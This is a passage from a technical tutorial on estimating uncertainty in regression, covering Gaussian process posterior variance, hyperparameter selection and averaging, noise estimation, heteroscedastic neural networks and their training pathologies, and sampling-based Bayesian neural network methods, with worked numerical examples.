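The amplitude s is the prior standard deviation of the function at any input. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance along the x axis before the function can change much. This kernel would need infinitely many features in weight space.

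### Conditioning on the data

To find the posterior variance, start with one observation y at input x₁, and write f* for the function's value at a new input x*. The prior makes f(x₁) and f* jointly Gaussian. Adding independent Gaussian noise to f(x₁) gives y, so y and f* are jointly Gaussian too, with

Var(f*) = k(x*, x*)

Var(y) = k(x₁, x₁) + σ²

Cov(f*, y) = k(x*, x₁).

The noise appears only in the variance of y, because it is independent of the function.

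Now split f* into a multiple of y and a remainder, f* = cy + r, and choose c so that r has zero covariance with y. The right choice is c = k(x*, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²). Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so observing y leaves the distribution of r unchanged. After the observation cy is just a number, and the variance of f* is the variance of r:

Var(f* | y) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

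With n observations, c becomes a list of n numbers. Let k* be the list of covariances between f* and the function's values at the training inputs, K the matrix of covariances among those values, and I the identity matrix. The same condition gives c = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k*, and the variance of the remainder is

Var(f* | y) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*.

The first term is the prior variance at the new input. The second is how much the data reduce it. The reduction is large if k* is large, which means the training inputs are strongly related to the new one.

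The matrix K corrects for overlap between the observations. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and there are two measurements at the new input itself. Each alone would reduce the variance by 1/1.1, or 0.909, and adding the two reductions would leave an impossible variance of −0.82. The off-diagonal entries of K account for both measurements being of the same value, and the correct variance is 0.048. The σ² term reduces the weight of each observation because of its noise.

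The constant room is a special case in which the kernel is 4 for every pair of inputs. With a noise variance of 1, one reading reduces the variance to 4 − 16/5 = 0.8, as in the earlier calculation. The formula also matches the weight-space formula, φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). For the straight line with a single measurement at x = 1 and noise variance 0.1, the kernel formula gives a variance of 5 − 9/2.1 = 0.714 at x = 2, as does the weight-space formula.

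The choice between the two formulas therefore depends partly on how much computation each needs. The weight-space formula requires inverting a matrix with one row per feature, while the kernel formula requires inverting one with one row per observation.

### An example with one observation

Take a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude and length-scale 1, a noise variance of 0.1, and one observation at x = 0. The covariance between f(x) and f(0) is exp(−x²/2), so the variance of the function at x is

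1 − exp(−x²) / 1.1.

At x = 0 this variance is 0.091, not zero, because the single observation was noisy. At x = 1 it is 0.666, so the observation has removed only a third of the prior variance there. At x = 3 it is 0.9999, and the model is almost back to its prior. In standard deviations, the uncertainty rises from 0.30 at the observation to 0.82 one length-scale away and 1.00 three length-scales away.

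These are variances at single inputs. The same formula gives the posterior covariance between the function's values at two inputs if k(x*, x*) is replaced by the prior covariance between those values and one of the two copies of k* by the list for the second input. In the example, f(1) and f(−1) have a posterior covariance of −0.199. Their prior covariance was positive, but the value in between is now known fairly well, so a function that is higher than expected on one side tends to be lower than expected on the other. The average of f(1) and f(−1) therefore has a variance of 0.233, compared with 0.333 if the two were treated as independent.

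### Where the data lie, and how noisy they are

As with the thermometer, the variance does not depend on the observed values. *Regression* notes that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. It holds as long as the kernel and the noise variance are fixed.

This property is useful for planning, since an experimenter can work out how much a measurement would help before taking it. Suppose she wants to know f(1) and already has the observation at x = 0. The variance is 0.666, and the options for a second measurement are:

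| Second measurement at | Variance of f(1) afterwards |
|---|---|
| x = 0 again | 0.650 |
| x = 2 | 0.404 |
| x = 1 | 0.087 |

The variance of f(1) stays above 0.632 however many times she repeats the measurement at x = 0, because even knowing f(0) exactly would leave f(1) uncertain. This is a milder version of Young's example, in which data from the wrong input did not help at all.

The epistemic variance also depends on the noise variance σ², because noisier observations give less information about the function. With one observation at x = 0, raising σ² from 0.1 to 1 raises the function's variance from 0.091 to 0.5 at x = 0, and from 0.666 to 0.816 at x = 1. Haußmann and colleagues note that observation noise affects epistemic uncertainty even though the two are different kinds of uncertainty. A wrong estimate of σ² therefore makes the epistemic variance wrong as well, and an analyst who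 sets σ² too low will underestimate both.

### How the kernel sets the growth away from the data

A single observation at x = 0 affects the posterior at other points very differently depending on the kernel. Each kernel below gives a prior variance of 1 at x = 0, and the noise variance is 0.1.

| Kernel | Variance at x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant function | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
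| Squared-exponential, length-scale 1 | 0.091 | 0.666 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| Squared-exponential, length-scale 3 | 0.091 | 0.187 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| Periodic, repeating every 3 units | 0.091 | 0.955 | 0.091 | 0.955 |
| Straight line, 1 + xx′ | 0.091 | 1.091 | 9.091 | 100.091 |

The periodic kernel here is exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/3)). It requires f(3) to equal f(0), so one measurement determines both values equally well. At x = 3, the epistemic variance is a hundred times as large under the straight-line kernel as under the periodic one. The observation does not help to choose between the kernels, because both give it the same probability.

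Far from the data, the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel is the amplitude the modeller chose or fitted, so it may not be a reliable measure of uncertainty there. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports similar behaviour in classification, where the estimated uncertainty far from the data converges to a value determined by the kernel and its settings. Haußmann and colleagues tested a Gaussian process and three neural-network methods on a one-dimensional problem. Within the range of the training data, each method's prediction intervals contained about the right share of new observations. None of the methods achieved this when the test included points outside that range.

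Models with a finite number of features can assign almost no epistemic uncertainty to regions without data. If all the features are bumps centred near the training inputs, they are close to zero far from the data, and so is the epistemic variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* uses a finite set of features to avoid a kernel matrix that grows with the data, and warns that this can degrade the uncertainty estimates.

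### Choosing the settings from the data

Few modellers know the amplitude, length-scale and noise variance in advance. These settings are called hyperparameters, and the usual practice is to pick the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed values after averaging over all functions. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π,

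where y is now the list of all n observed values. The first term favours settings under which these values are not surprising. The second term penalises settings that spread their probability over too many possible data sets, and the third is a constant. The observed values do matter here, so they can affect the epistemic variance indirectly, through the settings.

Rasmussen and Williams show that the choice of length-scale affects how much of the scatter in the data a Gaussian process model treats as noise. They generated data from a Gaussian process with length-scale 1, amplitude 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and optimised the other two settings. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because a rapidly varying function could account for nearly all the scatter. With a length-scale of 3, it rose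 to 0.89, because a slowly varying function left most of the variation to noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original settings than for either alternative.

With fewer data, the preference may be weak or absent. If the length-scale in the earlier example with a single observation at x = 0 is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, the observation has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1.1 under both values. The marginal likelihoods are therefore equal, and the two length-scales remain equally probable after the observation. Maximising the marginal likelihood would not favour either value, but whichever one the optimiser returned would be used in the variance formula as if it were certain.

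### Averaging over the settings

The Bayesian alternative is to put a prior on the settings and average the predictions over their posterior. *Bayesian complexity control*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that a fully Bayesian approach would integrate over everything unknown, including the noise level and the feature widths, and presents maximisation as the simpler approach.

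If θ stands for the settings, the variance of the function after averaging is

Var(f*) = E[Var(f* | θ)] + Var(E[f* | θ]).

The first term is the average of the variances under the different settings. The second measures how far apart their mean predictions are, and a model that uses only the single best setting omits this term. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (Lalchand and Rasmussen, 2019) derives this form for an average over settings sampled from the posterior.

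In the example, suppose the observed value at x = 0 was 2. The predictions at x = 3 are then:

| Length-scale | Mean of f(3) | Variance of f(3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.666 |
| Average over both | 0.56 | 1.126 |

The two variances average 0.833, and the difference between the means adds 0.293, giving a total variance of 1.126. This is larger than the variance under either length-scale alone, and larger than the prior variance of 1. Because the settings are uncertain, the total also depends on the observed value, which it would not if they were fixed. If the observation had been 0, both means would be 0 and the total would be 0.833.

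Averaging does not increase the uncertainty everywhere. At x = 1, the averaged variance is 0.521, which is more than the 0.187 from a length-scale of 3 but less than the 0.666 from a length-scale of 1. Fixing the length-scale at 1 would therefore overstate the uncertainty there.

Lalchand and Rasmussen compared the two approaches on four data sets. For the averaged version, they sampled settings from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They measured the typical error of the mean prediction and the negative log predictive density, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the test values.

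| Data set | Error, single best settings | Error, averaged | Score, single best settings | Score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 4.23 | 2.37 | 3.03 | 2.53 |
| Wine | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Concrete | 6.12 | 5.47 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| Airline passengers | 21.08 | 16.47 | 4.62 | 4.31 |

The carbon dioxide series shows the largest improvement. The model had 11 settings and had to extrapolate far beyond the 545 measurements it was trained on. The intervals from the single best settings were too narrow, while the averaged ones contained the later measurements. The mean predictions also improved, so the better scores are not due to wider intervals alone. Variational inference, a faster but less exact way of averaging, scored 1.99 on this series, better than the sampling method. The airline data were too sparse to determine several settings, so Lalchand and Rasmussen had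 to centre their priors on the optimised values.

*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging can give better-calibrated intervals, especially when there are few data or many inputs. The obstacle is computing time, because a sampler has to invert an n × n matrix for every setting it tries. Each inversion takes time proportional to n³, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Most software packages still concentrate on optimisation.

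*Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) gives an approximation that needs less computation. One of its terms, gᵀSg, estimates how much the means vary between settings. Here g lists how fast the mean prediction changes with each setting, and S is the approximate posterior covariance of the settings. The term has the same form as φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), with the settings in place of the weights. In the paper's tests, the method was usually closer to the true posterior than another approximation, although its variances were consistently a little too large on one data set.

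Averaging over settings also requires priors for them, and poor priors can spoil the result. *Uncertainty quantification in model discovery by distilling interpretable material constitutive models* (2025) recommends the fully Bayesian approach for future work, but cautions that choosing priors is not straightforward and that well-calibrated uncertainty is not guaranteed. The average also covers only the kernels the modeller included. If the true function repeats every 3 units, no mixture of squared-exponential length-scales will reproduce the low variance at x = 3. *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity* (2026) describes ensembles of Gaussian processes that also average over kernel forms, weighting each kernel by how well it has predicted the data.

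## Estimating the noise in the measurements

The formulas for the variance of f(x) require a value for σ². Sometimes a laboratory has tested the instrument and can supply the value. The analyst can also estimate it from repeated measurements at the same input, without assuming anything about the shape of the function. Otherwise, the analyst has to infer the noise and the function from the same data, and the estimate of σ² depends on what the model assumes about the function.

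### Known errors and repeated measurements

An analyst who knows the instrument's error variance can put it directly into the formulas. If the variance differs from one measurement to the next, the matrix σ²I in the Gaussian process formulas becomes a diagonal matrix with each measurement's error variance on the diagonal.

A published instrument error covers only the instrument. Draughts in a room, for example, can make temperature readings scatter by more than the thermometer's specified error, so the published variance is a lower limit on σ². *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section* (2025), a study of particle production at the HERA collider, adds an extra variance, which a neural network learns from the data, to the fixed experimental variance of each data point.

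Repeated measurements include the scatter from both sources. Suppose three readings at one input are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and three at another are 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3. The averages are 1.2 and 3.1. In each group the squared deviations from the average add to 0.08, so the total is 0.16. Dividing by 4 gives a pooled variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2.

The divisor is 4, although there are six readings, because the deviations are from the groups' own averages and not from the unknown f(x). For n readings at one input,

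Σ(yᵢ − f)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − f)².

The left side is nσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, since the variance of ȳ is σ²/n. The squared deviations from ȳ therefore add up to (n − 1)σ² on average, so each group of three contributes 2 to the divisor.

The estimate doesn't depend on whether the function behind the averages of 1.2 and 3.1 is a line, a wave or a step. Treating all six readings as one group would give a variance of 1.115, because the change in the function would count as noise. The pooled estimate is imprecise because it comes from so few readings. A 95% confidence interval for σ² runs from 0.014 to 0.33.

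Repeated measurements also have to vary in the same ways as the measurement the model will predict. Reading the same display three times within a second would not capture drift from day to day, and repeated readings from one thermometer would never reveal its constant offset.

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, used repeated measurements to check how well models estimate variance. They took over 130 years of daily maximum temperatures and, for each day of the year, treated the variance across years as the true value, which includes any long-term warming. A standard neural network with one output for the mean and one for the variance severely underestimated this variance, as did two kinds of Bayesian neural network. A Gaussian process and an ensemble of separately trained networks did much better.

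### One reading at each input

Most data sets have no exact repeats. A single reading says nothing about the noise if the function's value there is unknown, because the function could pass exactly through it. Two readings close together are more useful. Half their squared difference is, on average,

σ² + ½(f(x₁) − f(x₂))².

If the function has a slope of 2 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, the second term is 0.02. If the true noise variance is 0.04, an analyst who treated the readings as repeats would estimate it as 0.06. To correct for this, the analyst needs to know how much the function is likely to change over a distance of 0.1, which the kernel specifies in a Gaussian process.

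The usual method is to choose σ² and the kernel's settings together by maximising the marginal likelihood. Its logarithm includes a data-fit term, −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and a complexity term, −½ log |K + σ²I|.

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, suggests a simple analogy in which the function is zero everywhere and only the variance is unknown. The terms are then −½ Σyᵢ²/σ² and −(n/2) log σ². For 20 readings with an average square of 0.5, they come to:

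| Noise variance σ² | Data fit | Complexity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50.0 | 23.0 | −27.0 |
| 0.5 | −10.0 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |

The data-fit term rises as the assumed noise variance increases, while the complexity term falls. Their sum is highest when the variance is 0.5, the average square of the readings.

When the function is unknown, the noise estimate also depends on the length-scale. The course slides Introduction to Machine Learning explain that as the length-scale grows, the data fit tends to get worse, while the complexity term improves because the model is less flexible. The optimiser can therefore improve a poor fit with either a shorter length-scale or a larger σ², as in Rasmussen and Williams's example.

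### The same data with different amounts of noise

Two readings at inputs one unit apart show how far this choice can be from settled. The marginal likelihood depends on the settings only through the matrix K + σ²I. Suppose that this matrix gives each reading a variance of 1 and the pair a covariance of 0.7. Many combinations of a squared-exponential kernel and a noise variance produce exactly these numbers, including:

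| Length-scale | Prior variance of f(x) | Noise variance | Variance of f(x) at either input after both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.94 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.122 |
| Infinite (constant function) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.124 |

The two readings have the same probability under all three rows, whatever their values. In the first row, any difference between them comes from a change in the function, while in the last it comes entirely from noise.

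A second reading at the same input would help to decide between the rows, because it would exactly match the first reading under the first row and typically differ from it by almost 0.8 under the last. In the six-reading example, the marginal likelihood agrees with the pooled estimate. If the two inputs are many length-scales apart and the amplitude is free to adjust, the part of the log marginal likelihood that determines the noise is −0.16/(2σ²) − 2 log σ², which is highest at σ² = 0.04.

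Readings at other distances also help, because their covariance differs between the rows. For inputs two units apart, it is 0.24, 0.47 and 0.70. But this evidence is valid only if the squared-exponential shape is right. Suppose the true function is a smooth curve plus a tiny, rapid ripple that changes completely between any two inputs in the data set. Like noise, the ripple adds to the variance of each reading but not to the covariance between readings at different inputs. Distinguishing the ripple from noise requires repeated readings at the same input, or inputs close enough together to follow the ripple. If the model treats the ripple as noise, it does so because its prior ruled out such functions.

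### Finding the better explanation

An example in the documentation of a popular software library, scikit-learn's *Ability of Gaussian process regression (GPR) to estimate data noise-level*, fits a Gaussian process to 20 points from a sine curve. The true noise variance is 0.09. From two starting points, the optimiser reached different answers:

| Starting length-scale and noise variance | Fitted length-scale | Fitted noise variance | Log marginal likelihood |
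|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.569 | 0.134 | −18.4 |
| 10 and 1 | 1,000 (the upper limit) | 0.525 | −23.5 |

The second fit is nearly flat and attributes the whole sine wave to noise. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describes separate maxima like these as different interpretations of the data. Here the data favour the first fit, under which they are about 160 times as probable as under the second. But from a bad starting point, an optimiser climbs to the nearer maximum and stops without comparing the two. With ten random restarts, scikit-learn found the better fit even from the bad starting point.

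Restarting the search from different points is a common precaution. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) has only a length-scale and a noise level to choose, so it evaluates the marginal likelihood over a grid of values instead. In an example from *Noise Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression* (2022), a search that started close to the solution still took many iterations, and one that started from a slightly different point went to a corner of the allowed range. The paper's alternative is to calculate the best variances for each choice of the other settings and search only over those other settings. In the example, the remaining likelihood surface appeared to have a single peak.

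### Noise that changes with the input

Noise is often larger at some inputs than at others. In Kendall and Gal's example, a model estimates distances from photographs, and its estimates should be much less certain for a blank wall than for a richly textured scene. Statisticians call noise homoscedastic if its variance is the same at every input, and heteroscedastic if its variance changes with the input.

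A changing variance σ²(x) is harder to estimate than a changing mean. Even if the function f is known, a single squared deviation (y − f(x))² estimates σ²(x) with a standard deviation of 1.4 times σ²(x). Reducing this to a tenth of σ²(x) takes about 200 readings at similar inputs. The model therefore has to share information between neighbouring inputs, which requires assumptions about how quickly both the function and the noise change.

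*Regression with Input-dependent Noise* (Goldberg, Williams and Bishop, 1998) uses one Gaussian process as a prior for the function and another as a prior for the logarithm of the noise variance. It models the logarithm because a Gaussian process can take negative values, which a variance cannot. If the noise variances at the training inputs were known, the usual regression formulas would apply, with those variances replacing σ² on the diagonal of the noise covariance matrix. Less noisy readings would then have more influence. For example, if two readings of the same function value had noise variances of 0.1 and 1, the first would get ten times the weight of the second.

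Since the noise variances are unknown, the posterior has no exact formula. Goldberg and colleagues alternate between drawing the function's values given the current noise variances and drawing new noise variances given how far the readings lie from those values. They also update the settings of both kernels as they go.

They tested this on 60 points from a sine curve whose noise standard deviation rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. They ran 3,000 rounds of sampling and discarded the first 1,000. The estimated noise closely followed the true increase. The data determined the function's length-scale fairly well, at 0.22 ± 0.1, but how quickly the noise changes remained much more uncertain. Later methods replace the sampling with faster approximations, such as finding a single most probable noise curve.

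### A network with two outputs

In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a neural network that gives two numbers for each input, a mean μ and a noise variance σ². The mean is the network's estimate of f(x). To train it, people minimise the average over the data of

L = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

This is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density of y, leaving out a constant term. The training data don't need to include the noise level of each example, because the variance that minimises the loss depends on how large the errors are.

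The first term divides the squared error by the variance, so a small variance gives a large loss where the errors are large. The second term grows with the variance, so predicting large noise everywhere also raises the loss. With an error of 2, the loss is 2 if σ² = 1, 1.19 if σ² = 4, and 1.51 if σ² = 16. The minimum is at σ² = 4, which is the squared error. When the network predicts the same variance for many examples, the best value is their average squared error.

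The division also reduces the influence of noisy examples on the mean, as in the Gaussian process. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation and point out that it limits the effect of wrong labels. In their computer vision tests, it improved performance by 1–3%. *Halo* (2026) also finds that a network's point forecasts of time series become more accurate when the network learns the scale of its errors.

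In practice Kendall and Gal have the network output s = log σ², which changes the loss to

½ exp(−s)(y − μ)² + ½ s.

Any value of s gives a positive variance, and there is no longer a risk of dividing by zero in the loss. The logarithm also keeps the training steps a reasonable size. If σ² is 0.01 and the squared error is 0.04, the slope of the loss is −150 with respect to σ² but only −1.5 with respect to s.

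### Large variance where the mean fits badly

Training adjusts μ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is (μ − y)/σ². If the network hasn't yet learned the function in some region, its errors there are large, and it can lower the loss quickly by raising σ². The larger variance then shrinks the corrections to the mean, so the fit in that region improves very slowly.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the failure with y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the two-output loss still hadn't fitted it after ten million. It first learned roughly the best straight line and set the variance to match the errors. It then began to fit the curve from one end,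 and the part it hadn't yet fitted had less and less influence on training. A flat line through whole cycles of this sine has an average squared error of 0.08, so the variance estimate of a network stuck at that line would be 800 times the true noise variance.

This differs from the ambiguity in the Gaussian process because the correct curve has a much better likelihood than the flat line, but the training procedure fails to reach it.

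Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1. When the training software calculates slopes, it treats this factor as a constant. The slope for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β), so β = 0 gives the original loss and β = 1 trains the mean as ordinary squared error would. The size of the correction in two regions, if σ² has already adjusted to the squared error, shows the effect:

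| Region | Error | Squared error | Original loss (β = 0) | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Badly fitted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The badly fitted region has forty times the influence of the other region under squared error, one fortieth under the original loss, and the same influence with β = 0.5.

On the sine curve, β = 0.5 gave a good fit for a wide range of networks. Seitzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict how an object moves when pushed. The typical error was 0.0192 with the original loss, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. Networks trained with the original loss had predicted large variances for some of the hardest examples, which were the most important because they contained the physical interactions.

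On a small data set about yachts, the remedy with β = 0.5 raised the error from 1.22 to 2.35. Across twelve standard data sets, training with squared error was always among the best methods for predicting the mean. Losses based on the Student-t distribution, which allow for uncertainty about σ², generally gave better likelihoods. Seitzer and colleagues say that the best β depends on the task. Reducing the influence of high-variance examples helps when the variance reflects real noise, and a large β gives up that advantage. The same reduction does harm when the variance reflects a function that is hard to learn, and the loss can't distinguish the two cases.

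### Separating the training of the mean and the variance

Other remedies limit how much the variance can interfere with the mean. Detlefsen and colleagues hold one fixed while they train the other. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric measurements, compares its own method with the β-weighted loss and two others. One, the "faithful" method, trains the mean on its own loss and stops the variance loss from changing the mean or the internal features that both outputs use. The other has the network output the Gaussian's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and calculates the mean and variance from them.

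*Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) first trains the mean on squared error, then adds a prior on the noise standard deviation σ. The prior contributes a penalty of −(a − 1) log σ + bσ, where the modeller chooses the constants a and b. With a above 1, the penalty is lowest at σ = (a − 1)/b and rises on both sides, which discourages noise estimates that are close to zero or far too large.

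The problem remains current. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses the same shrinking corrections in data sets where some outcomes are much rarer than others.

### Variance that shrinks to zero

A large network can also make the opposite error. If its mean passes exactly through a training point, the first term of the loss is zero there, and the second term falls without limit as σ² approaches zero. The network then predicts almost no noise, although it has only memorised the noise in the training data.

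*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) finds that very flexible networks tend towards one of two extremes. Without regularisation (here, a penalty on large weights), the mean fits every point and the estimated noise vanishes. With even a tiny penalty on the weights for the mean alone, the network may fit a flat mean and treat all other variation as noise. When the penalties on the mean and the variance were varied, the fit changed abruptly from one extreme to the other if the penalties were weak. Good fits to both the mean and the variance lay between the extremes and required some penalty on each.

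This is the same ambiguity as in the Gaussian process, with the penalties in place of the length-scale. A penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on them, so the split between function and noise depends on the prior here too.

The noise can be estimated from data that the mean was not trained on, because the network can't have memorised the noise in them. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) train an ordinary network for the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data, using linear functions of the features in the network's layers. They include the intermediate layers because the last one may have lost information that matters only for the noise. For example, if one input determines the mean and another determines the noise, the network can discard the second and still predict the mean.

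They compared this with networks that learned the mean and variance together, after using the held-out data to rescale those networks' variances. For one energy in a data set of molecules, the negative log-likelihood was −3.46 with their method, −2.93 with the original loss and −2.86 with the β-weighted loss (lower is better). The β-weighted loss did better on California house prices, at 0.434 against 0.519. Without the rescaling, the jointly trained networks gave extremely poor estimates, because their variances had shrunk to nearly zero. The variances often still ranked the examples correctly by noise, and multiplying them all by one constant corrected the scale.

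Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the slow learning that Seitzer and colleagues reported. They suspect that some earlier work stopped training too soon, when the likelihood on validation data was best but the mean was still poor. Early stopping can't explain the slow learning on the sine curve, where training ran for ten million updates. The networks may matter more, because larger ones tended to do better on the sine curve in Seitzer and colleagues' tests, and Jordahn and colleagues mostly used large modern designs. So the failure is real, but probably less common in large networks that train until the mean stops improving.

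Held-out data prevent the variance from collapsing but do not isolate the noise. If the predicted mean is wrong, its error adds to the held-out deviations. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) explains that the network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then includes that error.

### The noise estimate far from the data

A network gives a value for σ² at every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) points out that nothing in the loss controls the variance at those inputs. The variance there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

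Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained several kinds of network on inputs between 0 and 10, with noise that grew with the input, and tested them on inputs up to 15. The true standard deviation of the noise rises by about half between 10 and 15. An ensemble's estimate of it stayed constant beyond 10, while a single ordinary network's estimate kept rising. Both were trained on the same kind of data, which gave no indication of which extrapolation was right.

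One remedy is to restrict the output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials* keeps the variance between the lowest and highest values that the network predicted on its training data. Detlefsen and colleagues instead make the variance approach a preset value η as the input moves away from the data:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν) σ²_net(x) + ν η,

where σ²_net is the network's own estimate and ν rises from about 0 near the training data to 1 far from them. Goldberg and colleagues' Gaussian process behaves similarly, because the logarithm of the noise returns to its prior. In their set-up the prior mean of the logarithm is zero, so the typical noise variance far from the data is about 1, whatever the readings were.

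Detlefsen and colleagues want the variance to rise far from the data because their variance output represents all the predictive uncertainty, including poor predictions of the mean. If σ² measures only noise, it need not rise there. A thermometer may be just as precise at 60 °C as at 20 °C, even if nobody has used it above 30 °C. Kendall and Gal therefore warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. The noise at 60 °C is a property of the thermometer, but until someone takes readings there, uncertainty about its size is epistemic.

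## Estimating epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

The exact variance formulas for Gaussian processes and straight-line fits work because the log posterior is quadratic in the unknowns. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the log posterior over the weights is not quadratic and the formulas do not apply.

Two weights are enough to show the difficulty. Let f(x) = w₁w₂x, give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one, and suppose that one measurement at x = 1 came out at 1.1, with a noise variance of 0.1. The posterior density is

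p(w₁, w₂ | D) = (1/Z) exp(−(1.1 − w₁w₂)²/0.2 − (w₁² + w₂²)/2),

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The exponent contains w₁²w₂², a fourth-degree term. The posterior has one peak at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), each on a curved ridge along which w₁w₂ stays near 1.

For two weights, a computer can find Z by summing the density over a grid. This gives f(1) a mean of 0.95 and a variance of 0.107. With ten grid values per weight, a network of a hundred weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights.

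Practitioners therefore estimate the variance from a sample. They draw S plausible sets of weights, θ₁ to θ_S, evaluate each network at x, and calculate

f̄(x) = (1/S) Σ f(x; θₛ)

V(x) = (1/(S − 1)) Σ (f(x; θₛ) − f̄(x))².

If five networks predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6, their mean is 2.2 and their sample variance V is 0.085. If the networks also output noise variances, V does not include them. Five draws give only a rough estimate of the true variance. For Gaussian predictions, the standard deviation of V is 71% of the true variance with five draws and 14% with a hundred.

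Taking more samples does not help if they come from the wrong distribution, and the methods differ mainly in how they sample. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes two families of approximation, one that samples from the posterior and one that uses optimisation to fit a simpler distribution to it.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs only the ratio of the posterior density at two points, so Z cancels. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ). Plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each round has four steps:

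1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Simulate the ball's motion in many small steps, using the slope of U.
3. Compare the total energy (height plus energy of motion) at the end with the total at the start. If it has risen by Δ, accept the new weights with probability exp(−Δ), and otherwise keep the old ones. If it has not risen, accept.
4. Record the weights and start again.

If the simulated motion were exact, it would conserve energy and the algorithm would accept every move. The acceptance rule corrects for the error that the small steps introduce. Over a long enough run, the recorded weights follow the posterior.

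The second step takes the most computation because every slope requires a pass through the whole data set. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze et al., 2025) reports that a common automatic version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, often needs more than 90,000 slope calculations before it starts to collect usable draws, whereas ordinary training may take a few hundred passes. The algorithm must also take smaller steps as the number of weights grows, or it rejects most of its moves. A run can also spend all its time near one peak. This would be harmless in the two-weight network, since both peaks give the same function, but in larger networks different peaks can give different predictions.

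Sommer and colleagues reduce the computation needed for sampling by training several networks normally and starting a short sampling run from each. Their sampler leaves out the accept-or-reject step and keeps the resulting error small by adjusting the step size. Each run uses 50,000 steps for settling and tuning, then 10,000 for sampling, with two gradient calculations per step. The method was up to ten times faster than approaches based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, and its predictions and uncertainty estimates were as good or better. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops versions that calculate each gradient from a small batch of the data.

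HMC is most useful as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, such as ensembles and variational inference. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern network designs, using the full data set at every step. The resulting Bayesian networks predicted significantly better than single networks or ensembles. Ensembles came closer to HMC's predictive distributions than standard variational inference did.

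### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on one of its peaks. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights already finds such a peak, θ̂. The method then computes the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log posterior U at θ̂ and uses Σ = H⁻¹ as the covariance of the weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) points out that this can turn a trained network, even a downloaded one, into a Bayesian one without retraining.

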